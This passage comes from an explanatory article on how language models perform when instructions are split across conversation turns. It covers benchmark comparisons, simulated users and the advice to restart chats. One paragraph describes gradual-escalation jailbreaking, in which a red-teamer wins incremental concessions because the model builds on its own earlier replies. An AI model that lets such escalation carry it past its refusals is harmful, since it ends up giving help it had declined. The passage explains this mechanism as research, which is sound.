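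The size of the loss also depends on the baseline. *SCB* (2026) ran the same three conditions on systems that listen and speak. All four commercial systems scored 5 to 25 points lower with one piece per turn than with all the pieces in one message. But GPT-4o Realtime scored higher with one piece per turn (76.6%) than with the original instruction (70.0%), because rewording the instruction as a list of pieces raised its score to 81.6%. A comparison with only the original instruction would have attributed to the conversation a gain that came from the rewording. One of the Gemini systems fell from 85.0% with the original instruction to 55.0% with one piece per turn, so the ranking for single prompts did not predict the ranking for conversations.

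### Stating the goal and finding it out

The simulated user in these studies knows the whole problem from the start. The model's replies affect only the order and phrasing of the user's messages, not the information in them. The user therefore gains almost nothing from reading the replies, while the model's premature answers fill the history and make its later answers worse. Someone who already knows the whole problem does better to state it all at once.

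A red-teamer also knows the whole goal from the start, but a model is likely to refuse if the prompt states it outright. Gradual escalation gets round this because the model tends to build on what it has already written, so each concession makes the next one easier to get. The same tendency causes trouble in the snowball problem, where the user needs the model to drop its earlier answer to get the arithmetic right.

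Feedback can also help when the goal is easy to state but hard to hit. A request for a sentence that is "76% formal" is fully specified, but neither the user nor the model can predict exactly how the scoring network will rate a sentence. The measured score gives the model information that the first message could not have contained without examples. Similarly, a model asked for an exact word count can easily misjudge the length of its own draft, and a program that counts the words can correct it.

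Finally, many people find out what they want only when they see a draft they dislike. The experiments that split instructions into pieces did not test this, because every instruction was written before the conversation began. Laban and colleagues also left out creative writing, where it probably happens most. Their 39% drop in performance comes from giving the model a finished specification gradually. A person who is still working out the specification has no single prompt to compare the conversation with.

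A user whose conversation has gone wrong can still avoid much of the harm by asking the model to gather everything they have told it and taking that text to a new chat, as Laban and colleagues advise. The new chat then starts with what the user learned in the first one, but without the model's wrong answers. In Liu and colleagues' work, an ordinary summary gained only about one point, so it is worth checking that the text contains the user's requirements and none of the model's guesses.
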